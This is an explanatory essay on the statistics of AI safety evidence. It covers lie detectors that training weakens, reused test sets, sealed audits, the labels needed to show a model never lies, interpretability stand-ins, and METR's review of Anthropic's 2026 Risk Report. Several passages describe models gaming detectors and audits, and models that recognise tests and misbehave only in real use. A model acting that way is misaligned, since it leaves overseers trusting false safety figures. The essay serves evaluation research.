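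If a developer measured a detector's error rates before training and checked no answers afterwards, the pass rate of the trained model has too many possible explanations. With $r$ as the share of answers that are reliable, and $a$ and $b$ as the shares of reliable and unreliable answers that pass, the pass rate is

$$q=ra+(1-r)b.$$

The developer observes only $q$, and training may have changed all three quantities on the right. Suppose 91% of answers pass. Even if the developer somehow knew that 95% of reliable answers still pass, very different models would fit:

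| Reliable answers | Unreliable answers that pass | Reliability of a passing answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 15% | 99% |
| 80% | 75% | 84% |
| 50% | 87% | 52% |

Training on the detector can change $b$, as the lie detector experiments showed, so its old value can't reliably rule out the last two rows. Checking 100 passing answers by hand would usually help to choose between the rows, whereas collecting more unlabelled answers would only make $q$ more precise.

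### Reusing a test set

Ground truth loses some of its value if the developer keeps checking against the same sample of it. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows none of the answers submits 100 random answer sheets and learns only the total score of each. The developer then flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which raises the average across all 100 sheets to about 51.3%. A majority vote across all 100 sheets will then score about 60% on this test, but it would score 50% on new questions.

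A standard bound shows how reuse weakens the guarantee. For $N$ models fixed in advance and a test of $n$ independent questions, every measured average lies within

$$\Delta=R\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the range of the score on one question. With 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model and 6.4 for 100, so testing many fixed models costs little.

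But if each result influences what the developer tries next, $N$ has to include every model that any sequence of results could have led to. Even if the developer learns only whether each model passed, ten results can lead to 1,024 models, which gives a margin of 7.3 points. The margin grows to 19 points after 100 results and 59 after 1,000, when the bound no longer guarantees anything useful. Exact scores reveal more than a pass or fail. These are worst-case figures, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the test will usually do much less damage.

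Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, study a stricter arrangement. In a *sealed audit*, somebody fixes the source of the test questions independently of training, and the learner can't choose, alter or inspect them. It receives only what a limited release of scores reveals. At each step the learner earns the decrease in its audit loss,

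$$r_t=\mathcal E(\theta_{t-1})-\mathcal E(\theta_t).$$

Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and the total reward is the overall improvement, $\mathcal E(\theta_0)-\mathcal E(\theta_T)$. A learner that gets worse and then recovers loses reward and then regains it. If the scheme rewarded only improvements, the learner could accumulate reward indefinitely by forgetting and relearning the same facts. With a finite sample of audit questions, the total can exceed the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, however long training lasts, provided that $\Delta$ bounds the sampling error for every model the learner could reach.

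That proviso proved important in their experiments. When they released the score on one reusable sample after every query, an attacker pushed the apparent improvement 3.24 above the true one on average, far beyond the limit of 1.64, and broke the limit in all 20 runs. Four restrictions each kept the gap within the limit:

- scoring each query on a fresh subsample of the questions
- rounding the scores
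- releasing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best
- releasing a single score at the end.

Giving models direct access to the questions is even worse. Models trained on a sample of 24 audit items appeared to improve by 2.39, while their true loss got worse by 1.50. The theorem still holds, but $\Delta$ is too large to be useful when a model can memorise the sample.

A well-run sealed audit can therefore guarantee that nearly all of an improvement in its own measure is real for the kind of cases it draws from, but not that the measure tracks the property it is meant to measure. If the audit counted alarms from a lie detector, it would correctly certify that the trained model sets off fewer alarms, even if the model lied just as often. An average can also hide rare failures. If a model starts to fail badly in one case in 10,000, its average loss on the audit will hardly change.

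### Claims that something is absent

One confirmed lie is enough to show that a model sometimes lies. To show that it doesn't, a developer needs a detector that would have caught the lies, and so must know how often the detector misses them. If a detector misses 5% of lies, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent lies is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=59$. A developer therefore needs 59 labelled lies, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5%. If the detector misses one, the developer needs 93 in total. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 lies without a miss, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

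Even 59 lies can be hard to collect. If the model lies in one answer out of 1,000, finding that many takes about 59,000 labelled answers. The lies must also be independent. If they come from ten scenarios, and detection outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 59 lies carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The developer could then rule out only miss rates above roughly 16%.

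Developers can save labour by producing the failures artificially, but the result depends on the method they use. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the attacks.

Some claims that a mechanism is absent come from looking inside a model. Because large networks are hard to interpret, researchers sometimes train a second network, made of parts that are easier to label, to reproduce the original's internal computations. They then trace which parts of this stand-in lead to a given answer. They might find no circuit for deception, meaning no connected group of parts that represents a statement as false and produces it anyway.

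This doesn't clear the original model, because the stand-in is only an approximation of it. If the original deceives people in 0.1% of conversations, a stand-in that never does so could still match its answers in 99.9% of them. A researcher who required 99% agreement would accept the stand-in, even though it lacks the deception. Two networks can also compute the same answer in different ways, as the attention experiment showed. And the search covers only the prompts the researchers chose and the circuits they knew how to recognise.

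Finding a deception circuit would be more informative than finding none, because the researchers could then suppress the corresponding activity in the original model and see whether its answers changed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

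### Tests that a model can recognise

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 90% of test tasks and never misbehaves when it recognises one. In 1,000 test tasks, its developers will see about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20. If the model recognises every test task, they will see none, and adding more test tasks will make them more confident in the wrong figure.

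A model may have learned to be more careful in situations that resemble its training, even if it has no plan to deceive its developers. Searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested is a weak safeguard, especially if the reasoning influenced its reward during training.

Making tests more realistic helps, but developers then need a way to confirm that the model can't tell tests from real use. They can compare test results with checked samples from real use, but those samples come too late if the test was meant to decide whether the model was safe to release.

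### Ways to restore evidential value

A developer can collect answers from the finished model, have somebody label them without seeing the detector's results, and measure the true and false positive rates again. The new rates apply only to that model, and the labels may contain more errors than before, as GPT-4o's labels did in the lie detector experiments.

Refitting a probe to the new model's activations is a weaker step, because a high AUROC shows only that a probe can detect the property, as it could in Libon and colleagues' models that remained harmful. Barez and colleagues likewise caution that a network may contain information it doesn't use. A low AUROC for a linear probe doesn't prove that the property is absent either, as the image classifier showed.

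A held-out diagnostic that uses different inputs is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Two detectors that each miss 10% of lies will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same lies. Measuring this overlap requires labelled lies.

Even a different measurement of the same output can reveal a problem. When Bindra also trained the brain-signal networks to reconstruct the recorded waveform, the waveform error fell for all nine people, but the average error in the frequency spectrum grew. A diagnostic is no longer held out once a developer has used it to reject a model.

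Developers can test whether something influences a model's output by changing it. If a model is supposed to ignore gender, they can remove the gendered words and see whether its decisions change. If its reasoning is supposed to determine its answer, they can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret. Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero in one network, and it kept its accuracy even though it still depended on the pronouns. An intervention that does have an effect can also mislead, because forcing activations to unusual values may put a network into a state it would never reach by itself.

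Checking outcomes directly, by running a program on hidden tests, reading the cited case or comparing a claim with company records, avoids most questions about what the instrument measures. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever happened during training. But someone has to be able to recognise an error, and a random sample will usually miss rare ones. When harm takes years to appear or can't be undone, people have to decide from indirect evidence before they can see the outcomes.

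### Judging whether the evidence would show a higher risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines many kinds of indirect evidence. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment.

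Each of these four alone supports only a weaker conclusion, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger claim depends on how they combine. If each independently halved the odds of misalignment, together they would reduce the odds by a factor of 16. If a model that recognises tests could get past several of them in the same way, the combined factor would be much smaller. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation, noting that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

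METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised this issue in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) disagreed with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the assessment.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the detection methods are more sensitive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has serious hidden misalignment, and models without it always pass. If the methods would expose the misalignment 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would expose it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%.

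In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of the August report as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring seem weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

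Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's evidence without collecting any themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because of limited model capability, which is only temporarily reassuring, and Anthropic warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.
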